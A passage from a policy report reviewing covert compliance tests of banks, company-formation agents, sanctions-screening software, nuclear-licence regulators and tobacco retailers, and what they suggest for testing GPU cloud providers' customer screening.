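| Low-risk control | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 391 | 48.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
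| Mentions the rule and penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |

Mentioning the rule, with or without its penalties, made no significant difference to how many agents offered a company without identification. Ignorance of the rule therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason agents break it. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found an exception in tax havens, where agents did respond when the email invoked international law.

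Findley, Nielson and Sharman worried most about the corruption profile, because it lowered the share of agents who asked for certified identification from 18.9 to 15.2 per cent, although riskier customers are supposed to get more scrutiny. Most of that fall comes from agents who didn't reply. Among those who replied, 34 per cent asked the low-risk customer for certified documents and 33 per cent asked the corruption-risk customer. This comparison is less reliable than one that includes every agent, because the email influenced who replied, but it suggests that the corruption profile put some agents off and that the rest treated the customer like any other.

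The same calculation weakens the strongest evidence that enforcement works. In a separate sample of 1,722 American agents, offers to form a company without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent of emails when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces disclosure. The share of emails that got no reply rose from 72.6 to 79.9 per cent. Among the agents who replied, the share offering an anonymous company fell only from 41 to 38 per cent. Fear of the IRS seems to have made some agents ignore the customer, but it did not make many more of them check the customer's identity.

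When offered extra money, fewer agents asked for certified documents, which the researchers took as evidence that a significant proportion of agents can be bribed. But offers to form a company without any identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent. That complicates the researchers' conclusion, though a change that size could be chance.

Silence was the most common result, and it is hard to score. The researchers sent a follow-up to agents that had ignored them, asking only whether the firm was still in business, and 91 per cent of those in the international sample ignored that too. Most silence therefore had nothing to do with risk. But 45 per cent of agents ignored the low-risk customer and 58 per cent ignored the terrorism-risk one, so the customer's profile probably stopped about 13 agents in 100 from replying. A cloud regulator could separate the two causes in the same way by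 including legitimate applications as controls.

Another weakness of the terrorism profile is that its warning signs were nationality, residence and work for Muslim charities. An agent who ignored the email may have been screening for risk or discriminating, and the results don't show which. A cloud regulator that copied this design could reward providers for screening people by nationality, which the BIS rule doesn't require.

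### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Applicants needed an average of 25.2 approaches to find an agent in a tax haven that would form a company without identification, compared with 12 in other developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. A later calculation put the rich-country figure nearer 10, but the order was the same. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company. The United States did badly, as only 10 agents in the American sample asked for certified documents, and agents in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to form companies without any identification.

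The figures for single countries are less certain. The researchers ranked countries that had received at least 25 emails, but a country with no failures in 25 could still have a true failure rate of up to 12 per cent, by the rule of three.

Regulation is the most likely reason for the difference. Findley and colleagues noted that several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license agents at all. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from a network of researchers who run field experiments, also concludes that compliance appears to depend on how vigilantly governments regulate and audit agents. However, regulation was not randomly assigned, and tax havens differ from the United States in other ways, including years of international pressure and agents who are used to foreign customers.

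A country's written rules are a poor guide to how its agents behave. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared each country's 2010 rules on financial secrecy with its agents' behaviour in the test. Agents behaved better in countries with stricter rules, but the rules accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries. American agents behaved far worse than US laws would predict.

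### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Governments had tightened the rules on company ownership in the meantime, but the share of emails that led to an offer of service without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent. Requests for certified identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, while refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

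These changes are too large to be sampling error alone, but the two rounds covered different firms because the second search for agents was more thorough, some firms had closed (including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose files were leaked as the Panama Papers), and others had opened. Findley, Gullo and colleagues therefore call their conclusions tentative. They say it is hard to maintain that the rules became more effective over the decade, which is a weaker claim than that agents got worse.

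One possible explanation, which Findley, Gullo and colleagues admit is speculative, is that agents who believe public registers now take care of ownership may stop asking for passports. Britain and the European Union had been building public registers of beneficial owners, but these registers did not require proof. One entry on the British register named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. A cloud provider could make the same mistake as the agents by accepting a registry extract as proof of ownership.

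The president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) complained in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers make sure forms are filled in correctly but don't focus on the real risks. An audit that checks only for missing paperwork would have the same fault.

### Real companies asking for bank accounts

For the next experiment, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), the researchers set up real companies in places that banks should regard very differently. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk controls. The researchers also registered companies in Britain, Delaware, California, the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and a trust in Pakistan. They were still trying to register a Pakistani company two years after they began, and told the banks so. A regulator that plans to test cloud providers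 with front companies from several countries should expect similar delays.

The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, asking to open an account and which documents the bank required. They found the banks through SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international transfers. They also approached about 7,000 agents that help companies open accounts. They say they kept everything in the emails true because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The companies were shells registered for the study and owned by one of the researchers. The consulting topics came from his work, and the turnover figures of $500,000, $3 million and $30 million matched the funding of his past projects. The researchers did not disclose that the enquiries were part of a study.

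Half of the emails contained only this basic request. The others added sentences about the rules, penalties or good reputation, or a statement that the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance.

Banks replied to 22.7 per cent of the 15,563 emails sent to them. Only a demand for secrecy and a connection with Pakistan clearly made banks more likely to refuse. Banks that received these emails were also less likely to ask for proper identification, because they mostly turned the customer away or ignored him instead of checking him more closely. Banks asked companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for the owner's identity less often than they asked the controls. A sixtyfold difference in turnover had no significant effect on how banks responded.

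Before the experiment, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict its result. The scholars expected much larger differences between risky and ordinary customers than the experiment found.

In about a third of the replies that specified identity documents, the bank did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's actual owner, so a representative's passport would have been enough. Checking a passport is easier than establishing that its holder owns the company. This is the most useful finding for cloud screening, because a provider's sales team could make the same mistake by checking the engineer who signs the contract and never asking about the shareholders.

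Findley and colleagues attribute the banks' behaviour to "organizational scripts", standard routines that staff apply to every applicant because a large organisation can't run on individual judgement. The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), says more cautiously that the results "may be consistent with" this account, and that theories from behavioural economics also explain some of them.

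Another, simpler explanation may be that banks send everyone the same list of documents, then examine the Bangladeshi company's file much more closely when it arrives. The experiment measured what banks told a stranger who emailed them, and the international rules call for closer scrutiny of risky customers but don't require it to begin with the first email. The results do show that few banks screened by risk at first contact. To find out what happened next, the researchers would have had to follow the applications through to approval, as they had planned to do for some of them.

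Low reply rates also limit what the experiment can show. Before it began, the researchers picked 95 banks that had ignored a harmless email and tried to telephone them. More than three-quarters could not be reached on the number listed on their websites.

### The British test of sanctions screening

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, openly tested a narrower part of customer screening. Firms must check customers and payments against the government's list of sanctioned people and organisations, and most large ones use software for this. In July 2022, months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had greatly lengthened the list, the FCA said it had begun using a new tool to test that software. This is a proficiency test because, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the FCA supplies a synthetic data set that firms run through their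 own screening systems.

The FCA reviewed over 90 firms in 2022 and 2023, according to Bossieux in *FinCrime Dynamics newsletter*. Comsure's *FCA assessment of SANCTION SCREENING systems and controls in financial services firms* quotes the FCA's September 2023 findings that some firms' systems raised no alert for certain names on the official list and that those firms couldn't justify the omissions. Several firms did not understand how their screening tools were calibrated or when their lists were updated.

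*Sanctions systems and controls in our firms*, published by the FCA in May 2026, reports that the regulator had assessed over 150 firms since February 2022. That number covers all its work on sanctions controls, and the FCA doesn't say how many firms took the screening test. When names matched the list exactly, 90 per cent of the alerts raised in the test identified the right sanctioned party. When the FCA altered the names slightly, for example with a minor change of spelling, 75 per cent did. Both figures improved during the testing.

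The FCA's wording leaves the most important number unclear, because the 90 per cent could be the share of alerts that were correct or the share of sanctioned names that the software caught. Suppose a firm screens 100 sanctioned names and its software raises 80 alerts, 72 of which identify the right party. Then 90 per cent of the alerts were correct, but the software missed 28 names. If the FCA meant the share of names caught, the software missed one exact match in ten, which is a poor result for the easiest kind of search. A regulator that copies this test should publish the share of sanctioned names missed and the share of legitimate names wrongly flagged.

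The explanations for the failures are more informative than the percentages. Some systems ignored one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Others had a character limit that long names exceeded. In some, an honorific or other title lowered the match score below the level that triggers an alert. Several firms had to ask their software vendor why a name had failed. An auditor reading those firms' written procedures could easily have missed all of this, since the firms had probably written that they screen every customer.

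Without test names, most firms would have had little chance of discovering the faults. The FCA reports that in 2024–25, 95 per cent of the firms that were screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022. Finding no matches could mean that a firm has no sanctioned customers or that its software can't detect them, and only a test case with a known answer can show which. Most GPU clouds probably have even fewer sanctioned customers to learn from.

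The FCA has followed up mostly through supervision. It says it is working with firms that had weaknesses to make sure they fix them, and that it will keep monitoring. It also published examples of good and poor practice for firms it hadn't tested. In a separate project, the FCA (2026) has built a synthetic data set with patterns of money laundering hidden in it, so that firms can test software that monitors transactions. A cloud regulator could build a similar set of invented usage records, in which a few customers split an order across several accounts or change their login country after approval.

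Like similar projects, the screening test measures whether software raises an alert but not how staff handle it. The FCA found that mishandled alerts were a common cause of suspected breaches. At one wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped mandatory escalation steps and missed links to a sanctioned ship owner. More than a quarter of firms took three to five days to close a name alert, and a cloud customer with access to a large cluster could do a lot of computing in that time. A cloud version of the test should include some alerts that staff must resolve, and record whether the account stays closed while they do.

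### Regulators' mystery shoppers

Financial regulators also make test purchases, mostly to find out how firms treat consumers. A shopper typically checks whether staff explain the fees and risks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has had a mandate since January 2020 to coordinate mystery shopping by the EU's national regulators. However, Regulation Tomorrow (2021) reports that only a limited number of these regulators had used the method when the EBA surveyed them. The survey covered mortgages, deposits, payment accounts, payment services and electronic money.

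EBA's *The European Banking Authority publishes a methodological guide to mystery shopping* (2021) describes the aim of mystery shopping as improving firms' compliance and so protecting consumers. A regulator could also use the method to test identity checks. A shopper asking about a business account could note which documents the bank requests and whether they are the owner's or the representative's. This would add two lines to the questionnaire.

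A shopper who wants to stay anonymous, however, has to stop before the contract, which is when a bank verifies identity. According to Shearman & Sterling's *European Banking Authority Publishes Report on EU*, national regulators also warned that one visit may catch an unusual lapse and that shoppers' impressions are subjective. Findley and colleagues made their own scoring less subjective by having two people classify each reply and a senior researcher settle disagreements.

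### Applying these tests to GPU clouds

Rented GPUs, like bank accounts and companies, can be ordered remotely, so a regulator could send written enquiries to cloud providers at very little cost. Findley and colleagues estimated that company-formation agents spent three to five minutes answering each email. The enquiry could come from an employee of a company owned by someone else, and the regulator would record whether the provider asks for the owner's identity or only the employee's.

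Randomised comparisons would be much harder to run on cloud providers, because there are far fewer of them than agents. The corruption profile raised the share of emails that got no reply by about 9 percentage points, and Findley and colleagues could detect that because they had sent over 1,500 emails using either that profile or the one it was compared with. If a regulator split the 209 GPU providers on SemiAnalysis's list into two equal groups and sent each a different profile, it would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. It would have to approach each provider several times, using both profiles, and accept a less precise result.

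Banks have advantages that cloud providers lack. Supervisors have examined banks for decades, American law requires them to arrange independent tests, and they can buy ready-made sanctions data. If banks still seldom distinguished risky customers at first contact despite these advantages, a rule requiring cloud providers to "know their customers" is unlikely to be enough by itself. The contrast between American agents and those in the Cayman Islands supports this conclusion, though it can't prove that inspection made the difference.

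Large GPU orders may be an exception. Scripts are most useful to an organisation that opens thousands of similar accounts, while a contract for 800 GPUs gets individual attention from senior staff, who could notice an odd customer. But the same staff want the sale, which is worth far more to the provider than one company registration is to an agent. No experiment has tested which effect is stronger. The banks' indifference to turnover doesn't answer this question, because a customer's turnover of $30 million is not $30 million of revenue for the bank.

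An FCA-style test of cloud providers would also need different content. The FCA supplies names and has a list of right answers, but under the BIS rule of November 2026 a company can be restricted because its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if neither company is on any list. The cloud version would need company files with ownership chains of varying length, some ending in a restricted country and some in an unrestricted one such as Denmark or Brazil. A provider that looked up these invented companies would find nothing, so the regulator would have to supply registry extracts or ask vendors of ownership data to load the companies into a copy of their database.

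Testing the vendors directly could save a lot of work, because one test of an ownership database would show which restricted parent companies all the providers using it are likely to miss. The FCA found errors and omissions in vendors' lists, and found firms that trusted the vendor without checking. The regulator would still need to test each provider's settings and staff, because two banks can buy the same software and set different alert thresholds.

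How well a provider screens depends on the size of the customers it misses as well as their number. A bank that misses one shell company in ten still stops most of the dirty money if the applicants are of similar size. A GPU cloud that refuses nine small restricted customers but accepts one that wants 800 H100s has let through most of the computing power the rule is meant to control. Large orders therefore need their own tests, but they are hard to test covertly, because a provider that signs ten contracts of that size in a year will examine the eleventh applicant closely and may well recognise it as a test. The regulator can instead test large orders openly, giving the provider twenty files in an afternoon, and keep its few covert applications for checking whether staff are as careful when they don't know they are being watched.

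## US government undercover tests of licences and controlled goods

Most of the researchers who tested banks and company-formation agents only exchanged emails with them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has incorporated invented companies, applied for official licences in their names, and had dangerous material delivered to them. The goods were radioactive sources and military technology, so the results apply to cloud computing only by analogy. But in each case a stranger with a plausible company and some paperwork wanted something that the government allows only certain people to have.

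The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the radioactive material that hospitals, builders and oil companies use. It has handed much of this licensing to "agreement states" (34 in 2007, 39 now). The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of this material into five categories. Category 3 starts at the amount that can permanently injure a person, and category 2 at ten times that. The main fear is a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

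### A licence for a company without an office

Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee how investigators incorporated two companies in late 2006, one in a state where NRC issues the licences and one in an agreement state. In February 2007 the companies submitted nearly identical applications for licences to own machines used on construction sites that contain small sealed amounts of americium-241 and caesium-137. Apart from a training course in radiation safety, the investigators found everything they needed on NRC's website.

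An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections, including a promise to return the machines to the company's office before taking them to a new construction site. The investigators faxed the promise, although the company had no office or construction sites. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

In the agreement state, an examiner telephoned after ten days and said that she would inspect the office and storage area before granting a licence. The investigators withdrew the application, so the state never refused it. The examiner may not have suspected anything, because the state's policy was to visit every new applicant.

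NRC's guidance listed 12 screening criteria, including a web search and a call to the state to confirm that the company was registered, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could mark them "not applicable". The registration check would probably have cleared the company anyway, because GAO had incorporated it.

The investigators then removed the quantity limit from the licence, which was on ordinary paper, and faxed the altered version to two suppliers. Both quoted prices and committed to ship, and one offered a discount on twice as many machines. A representative of one supplier said his company didn't confirm licences with NRC. It checked that the customer had sent the front page and that the order did not exceed the licence's limit, which the investigators had removed. Together, the machines would have contained a category 3 quantity. GAO didn't buy them, partly because it had nowhere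 safe to store them.

After GAO disclosed the test on 1 June 2007, NRC suspended this kind of licensing while it worked out what to fix. On 12 June it issued interim guidance to help examiners decide when an applicant needed a visit or a face-to-face meeting.

### Three empty offices

By the time of the next test, the NRC had told examiners to stop presuming good faith and to visit every unknown applicant. It had also built an online system for sellers to confirm licences. Sellers had to use it or contact the regulator for category 1 and 2 orders, but a copy of the licence was still enough for category 3.

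For GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), investigators set up three companies and rented vacant space for each in an industrial or office park. Each company applied for a radioactive source just below the category 2 threshold. The investigators left the offices bare so that a careful inspector would reject the applications.

The first regulator asked detailed questions about the business and its history, which the investigators struggled to answer, and requested a state business licence that they didn't have. The day after the visit, its officials said they could not verify the radiation safety officer's work history, which GAO had invented. The regulator closed the application.

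The second regulator refused a licence until the company had installed a secure storage container and warning signs, corrected its drawings, and explained how it would load the source onto a truck when the building had no garage door. It did not conclude that the company was fake. Requiring the installation before granting a licence works against invented companies, but it also makes honest new businesses spend money before they know whether they will get one.

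The third regulator, in an agreement state, used a longer and more detailed application form than the other two. Its official accepted assurances that the company would later build storage, hire qualified staff and set up safety procedures, and handed over the licence at the end of the visit. NRC's latest periodic review had rated this regulator satisfactory in every area. The second regulator, which refused the licence, had recently been under "heightened oversight" because of problems with its licensing staff. A cloud regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a provider with a clean audit will do well in a covert test, though three cases are too few to show that such reviews are useless.

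GAO used the licence to get a signed commitment to sell from one vendor, then altered the licence and got a second vendor to agree to sell as well. Each source was just under the category 2 threshold, but the two together exceeded it. Neither vendor could see the other's sale. A restricted company could similarly split its order between two cloud providers to keep each part under a threshold that the total exceeds.

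### Forged licences and one phone call

For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO bypassed the licensing offices. It forged a licence, sent copies to two American vendors, paid their invoices and had category 3 material shipped to its shell companies. An investigator inspected and refused each delivery, so the material never left the control of the vendor or shipper.

The only vendor whose check is known to have exposed GAO's forged licence was abroad. GAO had approached vendors in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America to test how US customs officers check licences for imports. One vendor contacted the agreement state to verify the licence before selling. The state recognised the forgery and told the FBI, which contacted GAO, and GAO abandoned the purchase. US rules did not require the vendor to make this check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

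GAO later gave up the customs test because some foreign vendors referred it to their American subsidiaries, whose goods would never have crossed the border, and others didn't use the shipper GAO had vetted.

### Buying military goods at home

GAO's 2009 testimony to Congress, *Military and Dual-Use Technology*, describes a test of export controls. Investigators used a front company and false identities to buy night-vision scopes of a type that American soldiers used in Iraq and Afghanistan, electronic sensors used in roadside bombs, and gyroscope chips used in guided missiles. They also bought triggered spark gaps, fast electrical switches that can detonate a nuclear weapon.

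All the sellers were in the United States. Exporting these goods would generally have required a licence, but few restrictions applied to selling them within the country. Any questions the sellers asked did not expose the front company, and they had not necessarily broken any rule. GAO then mailed dummy versions of some items to a country known as a transshipment point, and the parcels got through. Enforcement officials told GAO that they could not search every package leaving the country.

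The gap arose because the government checked buyers at the border, but the front company bought the goods inside the country. The BIS rule of November 2026 leaves a similar gap for data centres in the United States. A front company registered in Delaware could rent GPUs in Virginia and get the results over the internet, without smuggling anything.

### Which defences work on a customer who is only online

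| Check | Result in GAO's radioactive-materials tests | Nearest equivalent for a cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a copy of the licence | Caught none of the five altered or forged copies behind GAO's agreed or completed purchases | Reading an uploaded company certificate |
| Confirming the licence with its issuer | Caught the forgery the one time a seller is known to have tried it | Getting records directly from the company registry, bank or licensing agency |
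| Visiting the premises | Stopped two of three companies in 2016; the prospect of a visit ended one application in 2007 | A visit for large orders, a video interview for others |
| Checking a person's work history | Exposed a gap in the invented history of one safety officer | Contacting former employers and named clients |

Confirming a document with its issuer is the easiest of these checks for a cloud provider to copy, because it is quick and the customer doesn't need to be present. But nobody issues a general licence to rent GPUs, so the provider would have to confirm several smaller facts with different issuers. The check also depends on the issuer's own screening. In the 2007 and 2016 tests, regulators had issued genuine licences to invented companies, so a seller who asked would have discovered that the quantity had been altered but not that the company was invented. Checking a company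 registry can miss front companies in the same way.

Site visits are harder to apply to cloud customers. An empty room is strong evidence against a firm that says it will store radioactive material there, but a legitimate AI start-up may have nothing to show except laptops. For an order of 800 H100s, worth over a million dollars a month, a provider could still afford to send someone or hire a local inspection company. The visitor should find out who works there, who employs them and whose project they are working on.

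The personal questions that troubled GAO's investigators also work over video, but they may be less effective against the customers BIS worries about. The investigators struggled because they had no business to describe. A front company for a real Chinese AI developer can put engineers on the call who know how they will use the cluster. Questions about ownership, and calls to people the customer did not choose, are therefore better tests than technical questions.

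The second regulator insisted on seeing everything in place first. A cloud provider could adapt that approach by giving a new customer only a small allocation until it has confirmed who owns that customer, since the provider can keep checking after the sale.

### What a handful of attempts can support

Two of GAO's five licence applications in the 2007 and 2016 tests succeeded. In 2016 it obtained one licence in three attempts, which is compatible with the checks failing anywhere from about 1 to 90 per cent of the time. GAO also chose the two states in the 2007 test because they were close to Washington. In 2022 it tried to buy from two American vendors and succeeded with both, but the true failure rate could still be as low as about 16 per cent.

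The bare offices also made the 2016 test easy for inspectors. The two refusals show that inspectors can detect an unequipped office, but they are little evidence of how inspectors would have treated one with furniture, a storage container and an actor who had rehearsed the safety officer's career. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggests that a well-funded evader would stage an office this carefully.

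GAO's tests clearly show how a particular route works from start to finish. A regulator could use a few red-team applications to cloud providers in the same way before paying for a larger programme that estimates failure rates.

### Whether the repairs lasted

In 2003 GAO had recommended that NRC verify how applicants would use radioactive sources before they could buy them. GAO's tracker of past recommendations lists this one as "Implemented", with a comment dated 9 July 2007 that credits NRC's guidance of December 2006. Three days later, Kutz and his colleagues told the Senate about the invented company that had obtained a licence while that guidance was in force. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2008) reported only "limited progress" on the same recommendation.

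After GAO revealed its second test in October 2015, NRC wrote to all 37 agreement states and ran training and webinars on site visits. In 2019 it issued guidance that defined an unknown applicant more clearly, required an in-person visit to each one and added questions about security. GAO now counts its recommendation on visits as implemented. But the 2022 purchases used forged licences, so they did not test the new guidance.

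Sellers of category 3 material still don't have to confirm licences with the regulator. GAO raised the danger of altered licences in 2007 and recommended mandatory confirmation in 2016. NRC's staff advised against it in 2017 because of the cost, but in December 2021 the commissioners asked for a draft rule. After the 2022 purchases, the leaders of two House committees urged NRC to act immediately, according to Daily Energy Insider's *House lawmakers urge NRC to address vulnerabilities in purchasing of radiological materials*. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on the draft, with the fifth seat vacant, and it failed. The commission had also split two to two in 2009, over tracking category 3 sources. NRC had not changed its position by March 2026. It said it had sent licensees a notice reminding them to follow the existing rules on verification.

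NRC argues that the danger doesn't justify stricter rules, and its *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* maintained that its licensing rules "remain adequate, consistent with the risks they pose". GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) puts the cost of tracking category 3 sources and licences centrally at about $27 million over ten years, and cites Sandia National Laboratories estimates that one dirty bomb could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. On those figures, tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an attack over the decade by about one in a thousand. But NRC considers attacks unlikely, and it bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation, not economic damage. Another successful test purchase would not settle this disagreement about which harms to count. A cloud regulator should expect the same argument, because there is no agreed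 figure for the harm done when a restricted company rents 800 GPUs.

By July 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two parts of the Department of Homeland Security had carried out 21 of the 22 recommendations on radioactive materials that GAO had made to them since 2012, while NRC had carried out 7 of 18. Customs officials changed their procedures after GAO carried radioactive material across the border with a fraudulent licence in 2006, but GAO found in 2008 and again in 2018 that they were not applying the changes properly. They have since carried out the recommendations GAO made in 2018.

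GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them or fine anyone. If the agency does not act, GAO can remind it, as it did in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), or ask Congress to act. A House bill, H.R. 1636, would require NRC to track category 3 sources and make sellers confirm licences, according to Congress Docket. Fining the sellers would have made little sense anyway, because they were following a weak rule that let them rely on a copy of the licence for category 3 sources. A regulator that tests cloud providers may also find them following weak rules, since nobody has yet settled what counts as "sufficient information" about a data centre's customers.

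## Test purchases of tobacco, alcohol and other age-restricted goods

GAO's investigators made a handful of attempts, each planned over months. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, inspected retailers more than a million times between 2010 and 2019, according to *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Tests of tobacco shops are cheap because the shop has to check only the buyer's age, which is on an identity card. Governments have run these tests for about three decades, long enough to learn whether they change what shops do, how long the change lasts, and whether shops treat testers like other customers.

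### The Synar surveys

In 1992 Congress passed an amendment, named after Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, that ties part of each state's federal grant for preventing and treating drug and alcohol problems to keeping tobacco from minors. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the programme. According to its *About the Synar Amendment and Program*, each state must draw a random sample of the shops that minors can enter every year, send in underage buyers without warning, calculate the share of shops that sold to them (the "retailer violation rate"), and report the rate and its method by 31 December. The rate must not exceed 20 per cent.

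Between February and June 2025, testers aged 16 to 20 tried to buy vapes, cigarettes or other tobacco in 964 randomly chosen California shops, according to the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025). The statewide violation rate was 14.2 per cent, with 28.5 per cent in tobacco and vape shops and 6.7 per cent in supermarkets. In about a fifth of the shops, the clerk didn't ask for identification, and 59.4 per cent of these shops made the sale, compared with 1.3 per cent of the shops where the clerk did ask. Roughly nine in ten illegal sales therefore came from clerks who never asked for identification.

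A state over the ceiling can lose up to 10 per cent of its grant, compared with up to 40 per cent until 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Sale of tobacco products to individuals under age of 21*, the state keeps the money if it commits extra funds of its own to enforcement or agrees to a corrective plan. The ceiling also allows for sampling error. In 2023 California found a rate of 21.9 per cent and still passed because the allowance put its limit at 21.97 per cent (California Department of Public Health, 2023, footnote). North Carolina reported the same rate for the same federal fiscal year, and WFAE (2024), a public radio station, warned that the state was close to losing money.

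The national average, weighted by population, fell from 40.1 per cent in fiscal 1997 to a low of 8.5 per cent in 2011 and was 9.6 per cent in 2018, according to SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. Even with flaws in the tests, a fall that large probably reflects a real change in shops. But the surveys can't show that the visits caused it, because over the same years states also restricted vending machines, licensed retailers, trained clerks and introduced penalties for them.

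The state that loses money if the rate is high also draws the sample, recruits the testers and runs the visits, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. A state can lower its rate without cheating by recruiting testers who look young. Smaller states' figures also fluctuate. In North Dakota Health and Human Services' *Annual Synar Report FFY 2025*, the rate falls from 17.9 per cent in 2015 to 3.5 per cent in 2016, then rises to 8.8 per cent by 2018. A small sample or a new group of testers could produce swings like that without any change in how shops behave.

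### When the minimum age became 21

On 20 December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. Violation rates then rose sharply in several states. *Wisconsin Underage Tobacco and Vape Sales Decreased in 2024* (Wisconsin Department of Health Services, 2025) reports that the state's rate rose from 5.5 per cent in 2019 to 14.1 per cent in 2021, then fell to 11.8 per cent in 2024. North Dakota's rate rose from 5.7 per cent in 2020 to 14.9 per cent in 2021.

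California's figures suggest that violations rose because the testers were older, not because shops had become careless or were ignoring the new law. The state had already raised its minimum age to 21 in 2016, so its law did not change between 2018 and 2019. The violation rate was 5.4 per cent in 2018, when testers were 15 or 16, and 17.9 per cent in 2019, when they were 18 to 20.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access* (Hrywna, Kong and colleagues, 2023) summarises a separate Californian study with similar results. After the state raised its minimum age to 21, attempts to buy traditional tobacco succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time for 15- and 16-year-olds and 14.2 per cent of the time for 18- and 19-year-olds. Clerks find it easier to refuse a child than someone who looks almost old enough to buy.

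Tester age can't explain every change in California's rate. After the pandemic stopped the surveys for two years, the rate rose again to 27.7 per cent in 2022, even though the testers were the same ages. It has fallen each year since. The drop from 18.9 per cent in 2024 to 14.2 per cent in 2025 is the easiest to trust, because the state used testers aged 16 to 20 in both years.

For three years, the 2019 law barred SAMHSA from withholding money from states, and SAMHSA told them that it would impose no penalties for rates above 20 per cent in fiscal 2021, 2022 and 2023. States therefore faced no financial penalty for exceeding the ceiling while many of them were finding out how their shops treated 19-year-olds.

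### FDA inspections and rising fines

Synar measures a state's shops as a group, and North Dakota describes its survey as a check on compliance, not an enforcement activity. The FDA's programme enforces the law against individual shops. FDA's *Advisory and Enforcement Actions Against Industry for Selling Tobacco Products* describes undercover buy inspections, in which an underage purchaser accompanied by an inspector tries to buy tobacco, and neither reveals who they are. The inspector can also note other violations, such as the sale of single cigarettes. If the purchaser succeeds, the FDA soon mails the shop a notice, according to NACS, the convenience store trade association. Officials then review the inspector's evidence and decide whether there was a violation.

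The first violation brings a warning letter. Later ones bring fines, which rise with the number of violations and depend on how close together they came:

| Violations | Within | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | none (warning letter) |
| 2 | 12 months | $365 |
| 3 | 24 months | $727 |
| 4 | 24 months | $2,920 |
| 5 | 36 months | $7,300 |
| 6 | 48 months | $14,602 |

A shop with five or more repeated violations in 36 months can also receive a no-tobacco-sale order, which bans it from selling regulated tobacco at that address for a set period. It can settle the case or contest it before an administrative law judge. The FDA publishes the outcome of each inspection, including those that found no violations, in a searchable database. It warns that a shop's absence from the database doesn't mean the shop complies.

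The upper penalty steps are hard to reach. If a shop sells to three in ten underage buyers and has just failed its first test, it has a 30 per cent chance of failing the follow-up but less than a 1 per cent chance of failing four follow-ups in a row (0.3⁴), leaving aside visits that produce more than one violation. A shop that sells to eight in ten has a 41 per cent chance of failing all four. Without many more visits, the heaviest penalties will mostly fall on shops that sell to nearly any underage buyer.

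The inspector general found that the FDA almost always went back within 12 months to shops where it had found violations. But it collected the full fine in only 9 per cent of cases against shops with a history of violations, compared with 60 per cent for shops with fewer violations, and it seldom banned shops from selling tobacco when it could have. The inspector general also found that inspections in some states were correlated with neighbourhoods' socioeconomic conditions, which raised questions about how the FDA and its contractors choose shops.

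State contractors make many of the test purchases. The West Virginia Bureau for Behavioral Health reports that the state police made 1,911 undercover purchase attempts between July 2024 and June 2025. Of these, 145 (7.6 per cent) ended in a sale, down from 10.1 per cent the year before. The police pick shops from tax records, an FDA system, complaints and news of openings, so this figure is not comparable with a Synar rate, which comes from a random sample. They may inspect a shop only once per calendar year unless the FDA directs otherwise.

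### Alcohol licences in Britain

British authorities can threaten a shop's licence to sell alcohol, which usually matters more to the owner than a fine. In England and Wales, under the Licensing Act 2003, the police and trading standards officers (who enforce consumer law for local councils) may ask someone under 18 to try to buy alcohol, and the young person commits no offence by doing so. Selling to a child is an offence, and the licence holder commits a further offence, persistently selling alcohol to children, if the same premises sells to under-18s at least twice within three months.

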